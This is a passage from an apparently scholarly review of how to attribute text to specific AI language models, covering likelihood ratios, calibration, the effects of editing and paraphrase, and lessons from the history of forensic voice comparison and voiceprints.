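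Barlow and colleagues think repetition causes much of this exaggeration, because LambdaG counts a repeated habit as new evidence each time. They tried multiplying the score by the share of words in the text that occur only once, after replacing topic words with their parts of speech. A score of 50 for a 1,000-word text with 100 such words would become 5. This correction beat logistic regression in about 45% of tests across 15 collections, but it needs no calibration data, so it could be useful when suitable calibration texts are unavailable.

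No one seems to have published results of this kind for AI models. Bruckner reports an equal error rate and an AUC, as do many studies of synthetic speech, but not calibrated likelihood ratios or a Cllr. This gap matters in practice because forensic linguists, as Mikros observes, increasingly have to address whether a particular model wrote a text. Bruckner's published responses could help to fill it, because anyone can use them to fit a calibration formula on some models and test it on others.

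### When token probabilities are available

An examiner who can obtain the suspected model's token probabilities has something no linguist has for a human author: the actual probability of each word choice. Radvand and Duenyas use these probabilities to test whether a text is as predictable to a model as the model's own writing would be. The examiner runs the text through the model and calculates its log-perplexity, the average surprise per token:

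log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p(y₁) + ln p(y₂) + … + ln p(y_N)]

Here N is the number of tokens, and each probability depends on the prompt and the preceding tokens. The examiner then calculates the model's average entropy over the text, which is the surprise expected if the model had chosen the tokens. The test attributes the text to the model if the two numbers differ by at most a chosen tolerance, t.

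Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to three possible tokens at every position, which gives an entropy of 1.04. If a text uses the most likely token only 20% of the time, its log-perplexity is 1.25, and with a tolerance of 0.1 the test rejects it as too surprising. A text that always uses the most likely token has a log-perplexity of 0.69, and the test rejects it as too predictable. But the same model could easily have written that text at a temperature near 0, so the examiner has to know or test the settings.

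The guarantee against false positives assumes that the true source differs from the suspected model by some minimum amount on this measure. Another model whose text was exactly as surprising as the suspected model's own could pass the test, however long the text. The proof also assumes that no token has a probability between zero and some tiny minimum, which is realistic because computers store numbers with limited precision.

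The guarantee against misses needs neither assumption. For small tolerances it is

probability of a miss ≤ 2 × exp[−N × t² / (8.2 × ln K)²]

where K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The exponential term shrinks rapidly as the text gets longer, but halving the tolerance requires four times as much text for the same guarantee. The bound is also very cautious. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a tolerance of 0.5, it guarantees a miss rate below 5% only for texts of more than 130,000 tokens, which is longer than many novels.

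The test performed much better in practice. When Radvand and Duenyas compared three models' writing with human writing, accuracy usually leveled off after 30 to 150 tokens. With false positives held to 1%, the test detected at least 90% of the 300-token texts in eight of nine combinations of model and subject. The exception was Qwen on encyclopedia passages, where it detected 72%. These experiments used only human writing as the alternative, so they do not show how well the test excludes an unknown model.

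A separate experiment attributed each text to whichever of four known models gave it the lowest log-perplexity. False positive rates never exceeded 2%, but the method missed 14% of Llama 3's news articles and 10% of its encyclopedia passages. The four models also included Llama 3's predecessor, Llama 2.

Radvand and Duenyas also prove a limit that helps explain why siblings are hard to separate. In the simplified case where every token is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, the two error rates of any test must add up to at least

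½ × exp(−N × D)

where D measures how much the models' token probabilities differ. If D is 0.001, the error rates on a 300-token text must add up to at least 37%, whatever method the examiner uses. With 3,000 tokens, the minimum falls to 2.5%.

If the examiner has the token probabilities of both the suspected model and the only alternative, the likelihood ratio follows directly:

LR = exp[N × (log-perplexity under the alternative − log-perplexity under the suspected model)]

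A difference of only 0.05 per token over 300 tokens gives a ratio of about 3.3 million. Multiplying token probabilities is valid because each one already accounts for the preceding text. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) explains that such a ratio is automatically calibrated when both probability distributions are exactly right, but not when they are estimates.

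An unknown system prompt or a few human edits can make the likelihood ratio wrong. If the examiner's guess at the prompt raised the log-perplexity under the suspected model by 0.05, the ratio would drop to 1 from 3.3 million. The examiner should therefore try several plausible prompts and settings, and calibrate the resulting ratios on texts of known origin.

If a service doesn't provide token probabilities, an examiner may be able to estimate them by asking the model to continue the text from each position many times. In experiments by Radvand and Duenyas, 1,000 samples per position usually worked nearly as well as the exact probabilities. For a 300-token text, that would take 300,000 samples.

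### Numbers or words

Some forensic experts report a phrase such as "moderate support" instead of a number. A phrase is easier for a jury to understand, and it doesn't imply that the examiner knows the ratio to several digits. Avoiding that false precision matters when a change of prompt can alter the result as much as it did in the example above.

But people interpret such phrases differently, and a phrase like "moderate support" can't be combined with prior odds to calculate a probability. If the same phrase covers every ratio from 10 to 100, prior odds of 1 to 50 could lead to any probability from 17% to 67%. Numerical ratios also let other people check the method on outputs of known origin, using the Tippett plot and Cllr that Morrison and colleagues recommend.

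For AI models, it isn't safe to report a similarity score as either "strong support" or a precise-looking ratio without calibration, because both hide the fact that the score hasn't been calibrated. An examiner who has calibrated results could give the number along with the range obtained under different plausible prompts, which would preserve the information without overstating its precision.

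## How editing, shortening and serving conditions change error rates

A threatening phone call passes through a microphone, a telephone network and a recorder before an expert hears it. Text from an AI model also often changes before it reaches an examiner, because someone edits it, has another model paraphrase it or pastes it into a website that drops the formatting. The channel is everything that alters an output between the model and the examiner, including the provider's settings for serving the model. An error rate measured on clean, complete output can be far too low for output that has passed through such a channel.

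### How recording conditions affect voices

A codec, the software that compresses a call, discards some of the detail that the narrow telephone band leaves. Background noise masks quiet sounds, and a short recording contains few examples of each vowel. Njegovec (2025), in *Forensic Automatic Speaker Recognition*, passed high-quality speech through several codecs and compared the results with real telephone intercepts. Performance dropped significantly when the codecs did not match, and real telephone speech was hard to imitate.

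Speakers also vary from day to day. Morrison and colleagues list vocal effort, emotion, health and stress among the conditions an expert has to consider. They add that recordings of the same person tend to differ more as the time between them grows, especially over several years. *VoxAging* (2025) found that error rates rose with this gap in both English and Mandarin.

A fixed threshold rejects more genuine matches as enrollment recordings age. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) compared each speaker's earliest recording with later ones, using a threshold that accepted about 2% of different-speaker pairs in the first three days. The share of genuine matches that fell below the threshold rose from 5.2% to 13.0% as the time between recordings grew.

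### A validation under casework conditions

In *Validation of an ECAPA-TDNN system for Forensic Automatic Speaker Recognition*, Sigona and Grimaldi (2024) tested a neural network on recordings that imitate a real case. Each questioned recording was 46 seconds of a landline call with office noise. Each known recording was about two minutes of a simulated police interview in an echoing room with ventilation noise. The test included 111 same-speaker and 9,720 different-speaker comparisons.

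The simplest version of the system compared two embeddings by their cosine and had a Cllr of 0.258 and an equal error rate (EER) of 5.3%. The best version first adjusted each embedding by subtracting the average of the 100 most similar training recordings and dividing by their standard deviation. The recordings most similar to a phone call are probably other phone calls, so this step would remove much of the telephone's effect. Cllr fell to 0.089 and the EER to 2.0%. The weakest commercial system tested on the same recordings, an older one, had a Cllr of 0.593 and an EER of 12.6%.

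The best version was also the least consistent. When it compared one questioned recording with several recordings of the same person, the 95% interval for its likelihood ratios reached a factor of about 340 in either direction, versus about 7 for the simplest version. A ratio of 1,000 with one known recording might therefore have been 3 or 340,000 with another recording of that person.

In a later study, *Variability in performance across four generations of automatic speaker recognition systems*, Harrington, Hughes and colleagues (2025) used mobile phone calls by 48 men. A network of the same type as Sigona and Grimaldi's had an EER of 7.0% and a Cllr of 0.27. An older type did better, with 3.0% and 0.13. Harrington and colleagues suspect that the narrow telephone bandwidth favored the older design. The best method may therefore depend on the conditions.

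The average also did not show the large differences between recordings. The older network separated 38 of the 48 speakers perfectly from everyone else. Of the other ten, eight had a single problem recording that matched poorly with their other two. Those recordings differed from the others in background noise, voice quality, vocal effort or a combination of these.

### Why mismatch does more harm

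*InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 speech networks on recordings of acted emotions. The average EER was 8.3% when both recordings were neutral, 19.1% when both were fearful, and 25.6% when one was neutral and the other fearful. For every emotion tested, comparing neutral speech with emotional speech gave a higher average EER than comparing two recordings with the same emotion. These figures are only a rough guide, because the networks varied widely and the matched and mismatched tests used different numbers of comparisons.

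Two samples tend to shift in the same direction when a condition affects both, but they move apart when it affects only one. Suppose model A's sentences average 14 words and model B's average 18, and an instruction to be brief shortens both averages by 4 words. If B writes the questioned text under that instruction, its sentences average 14 words. If the examiner collects reference samples without the instruction, the text matches A's average and is 4 words below B's. If the examiner collects them with the instruction, A's samples average 10 words and B's average 14, so the text matches B.

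But matching the conditions does not restore lost information. Fear raised the error rate even when both recordings contained fearful speech, and two three-word messages would be hard to compare even if their conditions matched perfectly.

Real cases usually combine several conditions. Kamel and colleagues checked whether the effects simply add up:

predicted error with A and B = error with A + error with B − error with neither

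If the EER is 5% in good conditions, 9% with noise and 12% with strong emotion, adding the two increases predicts an EER of 16% with both. For the seven networks designed to recognize speakers, the measured error with noise and emotion averaged 0.9 percentage points above the prediction, but individual results ranged from 5.9 points below it to 13.9 points above. An examiner therefore has to test the combination of conditions in the case.

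### The same problems in text

Most changes to a model's output have a rough equivalent in speech.

| Change to the output | Rough equivalent in speech | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shortening | A short recording | Leaves fewer examples of each habit |
| Copying without formatting | A narrow telephone band | Removes one group of features but keeps the words |
| Paraphrase by another model | Voice-conversion software | Replaces wording and adds the paraphraser's habits |
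| Translation | An interpreter | Replaces all the words but keeps much of the content |
| Human editing or co-writing | Two speakers on one recording | Mixes in a second source |
| System prompt | A formal or casual speaking style | Changes many features together |
| Sampling settings | Vocal effort | Changes how often unlikely words appear |
| Compressed weights | A slight cold | Shifts all the token probabilities a little |

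The last three changes take effect while the model is generating text. An examiner can reproduce a known prompt and known settings, but a provider may not disclose how it compresses a model. The other changes happen after the model has finished, and an examiner can't reproduce them without knowing which person or tool made them. Sun and colleagues relied on that knowledge to succeed with translated and paraphrased replies.

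Mixed authorship can cancel otherwise strong evidence. Suppose an examiner has token probabilities for the suspected model and the only alternative, and the suspected model wrote 200 of a post's 300 tokens. If those 200 tokens favor the suspected model by an average of 0.05 each on the natural-log scale, they add 10 to the log likelihood ratio, which alone would give a likelihood ratio of about 22,000. A person wrote the other 100 tokens. If these favor the alternative by an average of 0.10 each, they subtract 10, and the likelihood ratio for the whole post is 1, which supports neither model.

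If drafts or an edit history show who wrote each passage, the examiner could compare the passages separately. Without those records, choosing the passages that best fit the suspected model would exaggerate the evidence, because some passages in almost any text will fit well by chance.

### Tests on conversations with AI agents

White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick measured several of these effects in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026). They collected 240,000 transcripts by having one model, the "detective", hold ordinary conversations with agents built from six base models and 40 system prompts. The 70 topics included returning a damaged item and persuading a friend to go hiking.

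The first experiment tested closed-set identification, in which a classifier chose the base model from six known candidates. The classifier used the frequencies of words and character sequences, and style measures such as punctuation and sentence length. It identified the right model 98% of the time from a few turns of conversation. The two most similar models were the smaller and larger versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and the classifier attributed 5% of the smaller model's conversations to the larger one. Training and test conversations came from the same collection, so the 98% applies to these six models in conditions like those the classifier was trained on.

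System prompts were harder to identify. With two candidate prompts, average accuracy ranged from 77.5% to 97.1%, depending on the base model. With 20 candidates, it ranged from 20% to 63%, compared with 5% for guessing. This approach needs about 1,000 labeled conversations for each combination of model and prompt, which is impractical when operators can rewrite a prompt in minutes.

White and colleagues therefore also built a method for deciding whether two conversations came from the same agent, meaning the same base model with the same system prompt. A neural network processes the agent's side of both conversations together and estimates the probability that they match. They trained it on 15 system prompts and tested it on five others. In every different-agent pair, the two agents had the same base model and differed only in their system prompts.

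White and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.77 when given one pair of conversations averaging about five agent replies each, compared with 0.59 for a simple count of shared words. When they trained the network on three base models and tested it on the other three, the AUC was still 0.75.

White and colleagues treat the system prompt as part of the source, but it is part of the channel for an examiner who wants to know only which model wrote a text. Their result shows that conversations with one model look less alike when the system prompts differ. An investigator could use the method to link two scam accounts, but a low similarity score would not show that the accounts used different models.

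### What shortening and paraphrase cost

White and colleagues tested altered conversations on agents built from a single model, GPT-4.1 nano. The starting AUC was about 0.87, so the losses in the table are relative to that figure, not to the 0.77 for all six models.

| What the method received | AUC |
|---|---|
| First three turns | 0.87 |
| First two turns | 0.82 |
| First turn only | 0.69 |
| Third turn only | 0.61 |
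| Every reply paraphrased by GPT-4o mini | about 0.77 |
| Three turns from later in a 24-turn conversation | 0.77 |

Cutting a conversation to its first turn hurt identification more than paraphrasing all of it. Later turns were also less informative than early ones, perhaps because later replies depend more on the preceding conversation and less on the system prompt. A majority vote over the later three-turn excerpts raised the AUC from 0.77 to 0.82. An investigator who receives only the end of a conversation should therefore try to obtain the beginning.

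Removing punctuation, changing the temperature and limiting the length of replies each lowered the AUC by less than 0.03. Testing on topics absent from training and using a different detective model also had little effect. Copying text without its formatting may therefore reduce this method's accuracy only slightly, but it could make a method that relies on headings and bullet points much less accurate.

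White and colleagues suggest that the method still worked on paraphrased text because it relies more on content than on style. With ten pairs of paraphrased conversations, the AUC rose to 0.94. But they appear to have paraphrased both conversations in each pair with the same model, so the conditions matched. In a real case, the questioned message might be paraphrased while the reference sample is not, and the loss of accuracy would probably be larger. They did not test translation, human editing or compressed weights.

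### Airline assistants and scammers

White and colleagues also tried the method on agents they had not built. They collected 50 conversations with each of five airlines' customer-service assistants. To remove details that could identify the company, they replaced the airlines' names, destinations and flight details and cut the first turn. The AUC was 0.867 for a single comparison of short excerpts and 0.927 for a majority vote across 50 such comparisons.

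These results are better than the 0.77 in the main test, but the task may have been easier. Airlines have different policies and services, so their assistants may give different answers even without any names. The 1,800 pairs came from only 250 conversations with five assistants, so the results could be quite different for five other assistants.

The other collection contained conversations between a simulated victim and suspected scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp. White and colleagues compared 471 pairs of conversations from the same scammer with 471 pairs from different scammers on the same platform. The AUC was initially 0.96. Scammers often send the same scripted messages to many people, and when White and colleagues removed messages that appeared in both conversations of a pair, the AUC fell to 0.81.

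The more relevant figure depends on the question. An investigator trying to link two accounts should not ignore a repeated script, because it is good evidence that they belong to the same operation. But it does little to show that they use the same model, since a scammer can paste the script into any system. Neither figure measures how well the method identifies models, because nobody knew which models the scammers were using or how many were typing their own replies.

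### Matching the reference sample to the questioned output

The most direct way to correct a mismatch is to alter the reference samples in the same way as the questioned output. If the questioned text is a 150-word post without formatting, the examiner can cut the reference samples to 150 words and remove their formatting. If someone probably ran the post through a particular paraphrasing tool, the examiner can run the reference samples through it as well. Samples from the alternative models need the same treatment, or the comparison will be biased toward the suspected model.

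When the paraphrasing tool is unknown, the examiner could paraphrase both the questioned text and the reference samples with a third model, so that they have at least one step in common. Njegovec describes a similar idea for speech, where cross-processing recordings made with different codecs could make the likelihood ratios better calibrated.

All of these alterations discard information. In White and colleagues' test, paraphrasing lowered AUC by about 0.10, even though it presumably affected both sides of the comparison equally. A wrong guess about what happened to the questioned text can also introduce a new mismatch. The examiner should therefore keep the unaltered samples and compare the results under several plausible assumptions about what happened to the text.

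Some mismatch usually remains, and the calibration has to account for it. Morrison and colleagues recommend testing a method on pairs in which one recording matches the conditions of the questioned recording and the other matches those of the known one. Calibration on these pairs then adjusts the method for how much two recordings of the same speaker normally differ under that mismatch.

Weber, Enzinger and colleagues (2022), in *Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System*, describe how much work it can take to match test recordings to the conditions of a case. Their case involved female speakers of Australian English and several questioned recordings of different lengths. For the case, they used test recordings with exactly as much speech as the questioned ones. The published validation covered three sets of codecs and a range of lengths. They ran the tests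 on male speakers first so that they could fix any problems without adjusting the system to the final test data.

### Pooling more output

Comparing several outputs from each source averages out some of the random variation. White and colleagues measured the effect on their main test:

| Conversations per agent | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.94 |

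The gain is small at first, which is a problem for investigators who have only a few messages. Fifty conversations are easy to collect from a commercial service, but a scammer may stop replying after three. White and colleagues consider three to five a realistic number for such cases. The examiner also needs independent reason to believe that all the pooled outputs came from the same model, since an agent may switch models between messages.

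As with speech clips, pooling conversations requires a new threshold. White and colleagues' figures imply that at their standard threshold, the share of missed matches fell from 25% with one conversation to under 1% with fifty, but the share of false matches stayed at about 40%. A stricter threshold would make better use of the extra conversations, though their results conflict on how much better. In one table, the method finds 76% of true matches with 7% false matches, and in another it finds 96% with 5%.

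Pooling outputs cannot correct a mismatch that affects all of them. In the earlier example, the instruction to be brief shortened model B's sentences to the same average length as model A's, 14 words. Pooling a hundred such texts would estimate that average more precisely, and an examiner with unsuitable reference samples would be even more confident in the wrong answer.

### Reporting results by condition

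An overall error rate can combine conditions in which a method works well with others in which it barely works. For GPT-4.1 nano, White and colleagues report 0.87 for three turns and 0.69 for one. An average of the two would mislead an examiner with a one-turn message, who needs the 0.69. Developers of attribution methods should therefore publish separate results for different lengths, languages, kinds of editing and combinations of these.

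Measuring a separate error rate for each combination of conditions takes many more tests. Four text lengths, five types of editing and five system prompts make 100 combinations, so testing 100 pairs for each would require 10,000 pairs. With fewer pairs, the error rate for each combination becomes unreliable. If a method makes no mistakes on 20 same-source pairs, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit.

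### Declining to compare

Morrison and colleagues allow an expert to estimate performance from tests under conditions on either side of those in the case. For example, tests on 200-word and 800-word texts might support a conclusion about a 500-word text. If the expert has no sufficiently similar tests and cannot run new ones, Morrison and colleagues recommend stopping before comparing the recordings. This also prevents the expert from seeing a striking score and then looking for reasons to trust it.

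An examiner should decline a case when nobody knows how the method performs under the case's conditions. For example, the text may be a short post that an unknown person translated and then edited, while the method has been tested only on unaltered English replies. Poor conditions alone are not a reason to decline, because a well-calibrated method then gives likelihood ratios close to 1, and dismissing those would be the defense attorney's fallacy.

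When an examiner declines to make a comparison, the investigator gets no answer. This may happen most often in serious cases, if offenders take care to disguise their text. The examiner can still help by explaining what would make a comparison possible, such as the rest of the conversation, an earlier draft or the name of the translation tool.

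## Validating a method before relying on it

Voice experts insist on testing a method under the conditions of the case, partly because examiners used voiceprints in court before anyone had tested them that way. A voiceprint is a spectrogram, a picture of speech that plots frequency against time, with darker marks where the sound is stronger. Examiners compared the spectrograms of two recordings by eye to decide whether the same person had spoken in both.

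### From a wartime proposal to 99.65%

Researchers at Bell Telephone Laboratories first tried comparing visual patterns of speech during the Second World War, hoping to recognize speakers in intercepted enemy radio traffic. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1944 report by C.H.G. Gray and G.A. Kopp that remained classified until 1960. Gray and Kopp called their work preliminary. They knew that a speaker's patterns could change with the microphone, the transmission, emotion or deliberate disguise, so they proposed measuring many features together and checking the closest visual match by listening to the recordings. They also wanted to find out how common each feature was among the relevant speakers. But their report contained no error rates, and there is no evidence that anyone tested the procedure in the field.

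Lawrence Kersta, also of Bell Laboratories, promoted a much simpler version in 1962. The examiner placed spectrograms of the same ten common words side by side and matched them by eye. Kersta reported that 99.65% of identifications were correct. According to OSAC, the examiners were high-school students who had a week's training and never heard the recordings. *Voiceprints, like fingerprints, may be unique and almost unchangeable* (1962), a magazine summary, describes a similar test. Each card showed a spectrogram of one person saying one word, and examiners sorted the shuffled cards by speaker. They were right in more than 97% of about 25,000 decisions.

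Three conditions made Kersta's tests easier than a criminal case, and studies of AI models often share them.

| Kersta's tests | A criminal case | A similar test of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| The true speaker was always among the candidates | The caller may be someone the police have never recorded | Every test text comes from a listed model |
| The recordings dated from about the same time | Months may separate the two recordings | Reference and test samples come from the same collection run |
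| Speakers said the same words in isolation | The words differ, and neighboring sounds alter them | Both samples answer the same prompts |

The first condition, a closed set, is especially misleading, because when the true speaker is absent, the closest match is an innocent person. Michigan State Police's *Voice Identification Research* describes a 1968 test of this by Kenneth Stevens and colleagues. Observers had reference spectrograms of eight speakers and judged 32 more spectrograms, of which either four or 16 came from other people. They wrongly attributed many of these to one of the eight. People who listened to the recordings made considerably fewer such mistakes. The observers had very little training, so experts might have done better, but by then two research groups had obtained much higher error rates than Kersta's.

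Kersta also had a commercial interest in the method. He sold a spectrograph under the trade name "Voiceprint", trained police officers to use it and testified in criminal cases. In *People v. King* (1968), seven experts testified against his claims. The appeals court recorded his admission that the process was an art and his opinion entirely subjective, and it rejected the evidence, but other courts accepted it. *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony* (Morrison and Thompson, 2017) cites a count of 22 published rulings for admission and 15 against between 1967 and 1999. David Shawn Pope, who was convicted partly on voiceprint analysis, spent 15 years in prison before DNA testing cleared him in 2001, according to Scientific American's *Voice Analysis Should Be Used with Caution in Court*.

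### What better tests found

Oscar Tosi of Michigan State University ran a far larger test between 1968 and 1970. His team recorded 250 students in two sessions, saying the clue words alone and in sentences. Twenty-nine examiners made nearly 35,000 comparisons. Some trials left out the true speaker. Averaged over all conditions in the first half of the study, examiners identified the wrong person in 4.3% of trials and missed a true match in 4.6%. In the conditions closest to casework, these rates were about 6% and 13%.

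The examiners had to reach a decision in every comparison. Tosi's team estimated that if they could have answered "no opinion", they would have decided 74% of the comparisons, and the error rates would have fallen to about 2% and 5%. A later survey of 2,000 comparisons by FBI examiners found error rates of 0.31% and 0.53%, but the examiners had reached a decision in only 34.8% of the comparisons.

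An examiner who declines difficult comparisons will usually make fewer mistakes, if they can tell which ones are difficult. Poza and Begault (2005) object in *Voice Identification and Elimination* that voiceprint examiners had no objective criteria for judging difficulty, so experience could not guarantee fewer false identifications. Another problem with the FBI's figures is that nobody knows for certain who was speaking in most real cases.

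Tosi's results did not satisfy the critics. Bolt, Cooper and colleagues (1973) reviewed the new research in *Speaker identification by speech spectrograms* and repeated their earlier conclusion that nobody had scientifically established the method's reliability under practical conditions. The FBI then asked the National Academy of Sciences for a study, which appeared in 1979. The FBI agent Koenig reported in *Results of the National Academy of Sciences' Study* that the committee found the known error rates applied to only a few of the many combinations of conditions in real cases, and that it advised great caution.

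The FBI stopped using voiceprints in court after that study, though Morrison and Thompson report that it kept using them to guide investigations until 2011. The International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics (IAFPA), the field's main professional body, dissociated itself from the method in 2007. IAFPA's *Resolutions* state that the method has no scientific foundation and that nobody should use it in casework.

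### The 2021 consensus

Error rates from a study do not tell a court whether a method is good enough for a particular case. The 2021 consensus by Morrison and colleagues addresses that question for systems that calculate numerical likelihood ratios from measurements and statistical models. It recommends roughly this procedure:

1. The expert states the two competing propositions, including the relevant population, and describes the conditions of both recordings in the case.
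2. The expert collects test recordings that represent that population and those conditions, and forms same-speaker and different-speaker pairs. In each pair, one recording resembles the questioned recording and the other resembles the known one.
3. The expert keeps the test speakers out of all the training data, including the data used for calibration.
4. The expert runs the system on the test pairs and reports its Cllr, which summarizes the quality of the likelihood ratios, and a Tippett plot, which shows all of them. If these reveal poor calibration, the expert stops.
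5. The expert runs the system on the recordings in the case and checks that the likelihood ratio falls within the range on the Tippett plot, or just beyond it.

An expert who can't obtain suitable data for the second step should stop there. Whether the data are suitable is a subjective judgment, and under the consensus, experts should tell the court so and explain their reasons. But they make this judgment before they see the result for the case, which leaves less room for bias than judging the voices directly.

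The third step excludes speakers, not just recordings. A system trained on one recording of a person has learned something about that person's voice, so it will probably do better on another recording of that person than on a stranger's. If recordings are scarce, the expert can reuse them through cross-validation. To calibrate the score for a comparison between speakers A and B, for example, the expert leaves out every score that involves A or B, fits the calibration formula to the rest, and repeats this for the next pair.

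The same rule for AI models would exclude every output of a test model from the training data. Closed-set classifiers usually have to be trained on outputs from the models they are tested on, so their accuracy figures can't validate a claim about an unfamiliar model.

The last step can reveal that the test data came from the wrong population or did not match the conditions of the case.

### Why a Cllr below 1 is enough

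The consensus sets no minimum accuracy. If a system is well calibrated and the test data suit the case, any Cllr below 1 is acceptable, because the system then provides some useful information.

A very weak system can still be perfectly calibrated. For example, a system might give a likelihood ratio of 2 for two-thirds of same-source pairs and one-third of different-source pairs, and ½ for all the others. It is perfectly calibrated because a result of 2 is twice as likely when the sources are the same as when they differ, and a result of ½ is half as likely. But it supports the wrong hypothesis a third of the time, and its Cllr is 0.92.

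A court that required a Cllr below 0.5 would exclude this evidence, even though it wouldn't mislead anyone who understood it. Someone who started at even odds would correctly move to a probability of 67%. A "match" reported by the same system without a likelihood ratio would be far more dangerous, because a jury might take it as an identification. The voiceprint examiners' testimony had this defect, regardless of their error rate.

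A system that separates the sources well can have a Cllr below 1 even if it is poorly calibrated, for example because all its ratios are somewhat too high. This is why the consensus also requires a Tippett plot. The measured Cllr is also only an estimate. With only ten test pairs, chance could easily push the weak system's Cllr above 1 or make a useless system look slightly informative.

### The objection from expert listeners

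Many voice experts listen closely to the recordings, measure selected features and form an overall opinion without using a statistical model. Kirchhübel, Brown and Foulkes (2023), in *What does method validation look like for forensic voice comparison*, argue that the consensus doesn't fit this kind of work because nobody can separate the method from the analyst. For example, an analyst comparing the pitch of two voices decides whether the recordings are good enough, which passages have similar vocal effort, and which software settings and averages to use. Validating each feature separately would take an enormous number of tests, and many features have no true value to test against.

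They propose testing the analyst instead, and describe one such test. Brown chose nine pairs of recordings from a database that Kirchhübel did not know, and a panel selected one pair. In one recording, a man reported a crime to the police by telephone, and in the other, a man asked a car dealer about buying a car. Kirchhübel analyzed the pair as if it were a real case. Foulkes did his own analysis without knowing the answer and then reviewed Kirchhübel's. Both correctly concluded that the evidence supported the same man speaking in both recordings. Kirchhübel rated the support "moderately strong" and Foulkes "moderate".

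The test let Foulkes check how Kirchhübel had worked, but a guess would have been right half the time. Morrison made this objection in a response titled *A single test pair does not a method validation make* (2023), and suggested that a practical test might need recordings from the upper tens to the lower hundreds of speakers.

Kirchhübel and colleagues answered in *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* that a comparison takes an analyst at least ten hours, so 100 same-speaker and 100 different-speaker tests would take at least 2,000 hours, or about 50 working weeks. The analyst would then have to repeat the work for cases with different kinds of recordings or speakers. They also said they had offered the single pair as one part of a portfolio of tests that an analyst would build up over a career. They argued that switching entirely to automatic systems would leave many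 cases unexamined, because some recordings are too poor for those systems.

The consensus was written for a different kind of method, and following it would take too much work for an expert working alone. But the difficulty of measuring an error rate is no evidence that the rate is low. Sharing the work would help, and government laboratories in Europe already take part in joint exercises. Twenty analysts could complete 200 comparisons if each worked about 100 hours. The measured error rate would be for the group, though, and an individual analyst's rate could be much higher or lower.

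Automatic comparison of AI models takes little effort, so the developers of those methods can't make the same argument. That argument would apply to a linguist who reads a questioned post alongside reference samples and gives an opinion about which model wrote it. The linguist would have even less to rely on than a phonetician, because models change too quickly for anyone to gain decades of experience with them.

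### A perfect result that did not last

*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, August 2026) shows how a method for comparing AI models can pass one test perfectly and fail the next. The study examined whether two endpoints serve models from the same family, using only the number of prompt tokens that each endpoint reports for billing. Models with the same tokenizer should divide a text into the same number of tokens. A hidden system prompt raises the count, but by the same amount for every request.

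Chen sent 30 texts to both endpoints, including Chinese text, computer code and emoji, and subtracted one endpoint's count from the other's for each text. The score is the share of texts with the most common difference:

score = texts with the most common difference / texts with valid counts from both endpoints

Suppose endpoint A reports 10, 14, 20, 31 and 45 tokens for five texts, and endpoint B reports 17, 21, 27, 38 and 50. The differences are 7, 7, 7, 7 and 5, so the score is 4/5, or 0.8.

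Chen divided 24 pairs of endpoints into a development set for choosing the threshold and a holdout set for testing it. Each set had six pairs from the same family and six from different families, and Chen measured every pair three times. In the development set, each same-family pair averaged at least 0.789 and each different-family pair at most 0.533. Any threshold between these values would have separated the two groups, and Chen's rule for choosing one gave 0.725.

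Chen then froze the threshold before collecting the holdout results so that they could not influence it. Chen also chose in advance which measurements would count, and recorded a checksum of the calibration file so that any later change would be detectable.

The holdout results were much worse:

| Holdout pairs | Classified as same | Classified as different | No valid result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six from the same family | 2 | 2 | 2 |
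| Six from different families | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One missed pair, dated versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, scored 0.433. In the development set, V4 Flash and V4 Pro had scored 0.789 and passed. The other missed pair, two Qwen 3.8 models, scored 0.544. Chen couldn't determine whether the cause was a new tokenizer, a different template around the user's message or the provider's routing.

Chen concludes that a high score is good evidence that two endpoints divide and wrap text in the same way, which is narrower than family membership because models from one family don't always do this. Testing more development pairs of the same kind would not have revealed this problem, just as using more of Kersta's shuffled cards would not have shown what happens when the true speaker is missing.

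Lowering the threshold to 0.43 would catch both missed pairs, but it would also create false matches, because some unrelated pairs in the development set scored as high as 0.533. The change would also turn the holdout set into development data, so Chen says that any revised method needs a new holdout set.

This design is careful but still has gaps by the standards of the voice consensus. At least three holdout pairs include a model that Chen had already used in development, such as GLM 5.3 Flash. This overlap probably matters little when development sets only a single threshold, but it would matter for a trained network. The "same family" labels come from the names in a service's catalog, which do not prove shared ancestry. Chen also reports classifications rather than likelihood ratios, so there is no Cllr or Tippett plot.

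### "Uninformative" is different from "different"

Half of the holdout pairs had no valid result. A valid result required three informative measurements, and Chen counted a measurement as informative only if at least 20 texts, and at least 80% of the total, had valid token counts from both endpoints. Three of the pairs without a valid result included an endpoint that rejected too many requests under its rate limits. In two others, the Gemini endpoint answered but left out the token counts. In the last pair, Chen's account settings blocked access to an endpoint.

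Software could easily treat a missing count as a mismatch and give the failed measurements a score of zero. The method would then have appeared to reject all six different-family pairs correctly, although four had too few informative measurements for a result. It would also have wrongly rejected two more same-family pairs. In an audit, the same error could lead to an accusation against an honest provider because a rate limit had caused measurements to fail.

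Excluding failed measurements without saying so is also misleading. Chen's method classified four of the six measurable pairs correctly, but an auditor choosing a method also needs to know that it gave no answer for the other six pairs. The FBI's low error rates require the same caution because its examiners declined to judge about two-thirds of the comparisons. Chen's criteria for declining are at least objective and fixed in advance, unlike the voiceprint examiners' criteria.

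An uninformative measurement also differs from weak evidence, because it gives the examiner too little information to calculate a likelihood ratio. Weak evidence has a ratio near 1 and can still add to other evidence.

### How little a small test can show

Chen's method found two of the four measurable same-family pairs, or 50%. With only four pairs, the true rate could be very different. Chen reports a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 85%, using the Wilson method, which works reasonably well for small samples. If researchers repeated the study many times with new pairs, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

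When a method makes no mistakes on n pairs, the lower end of the Wilson interval has a simple formula:

lower limit = n / (n + 3.84)

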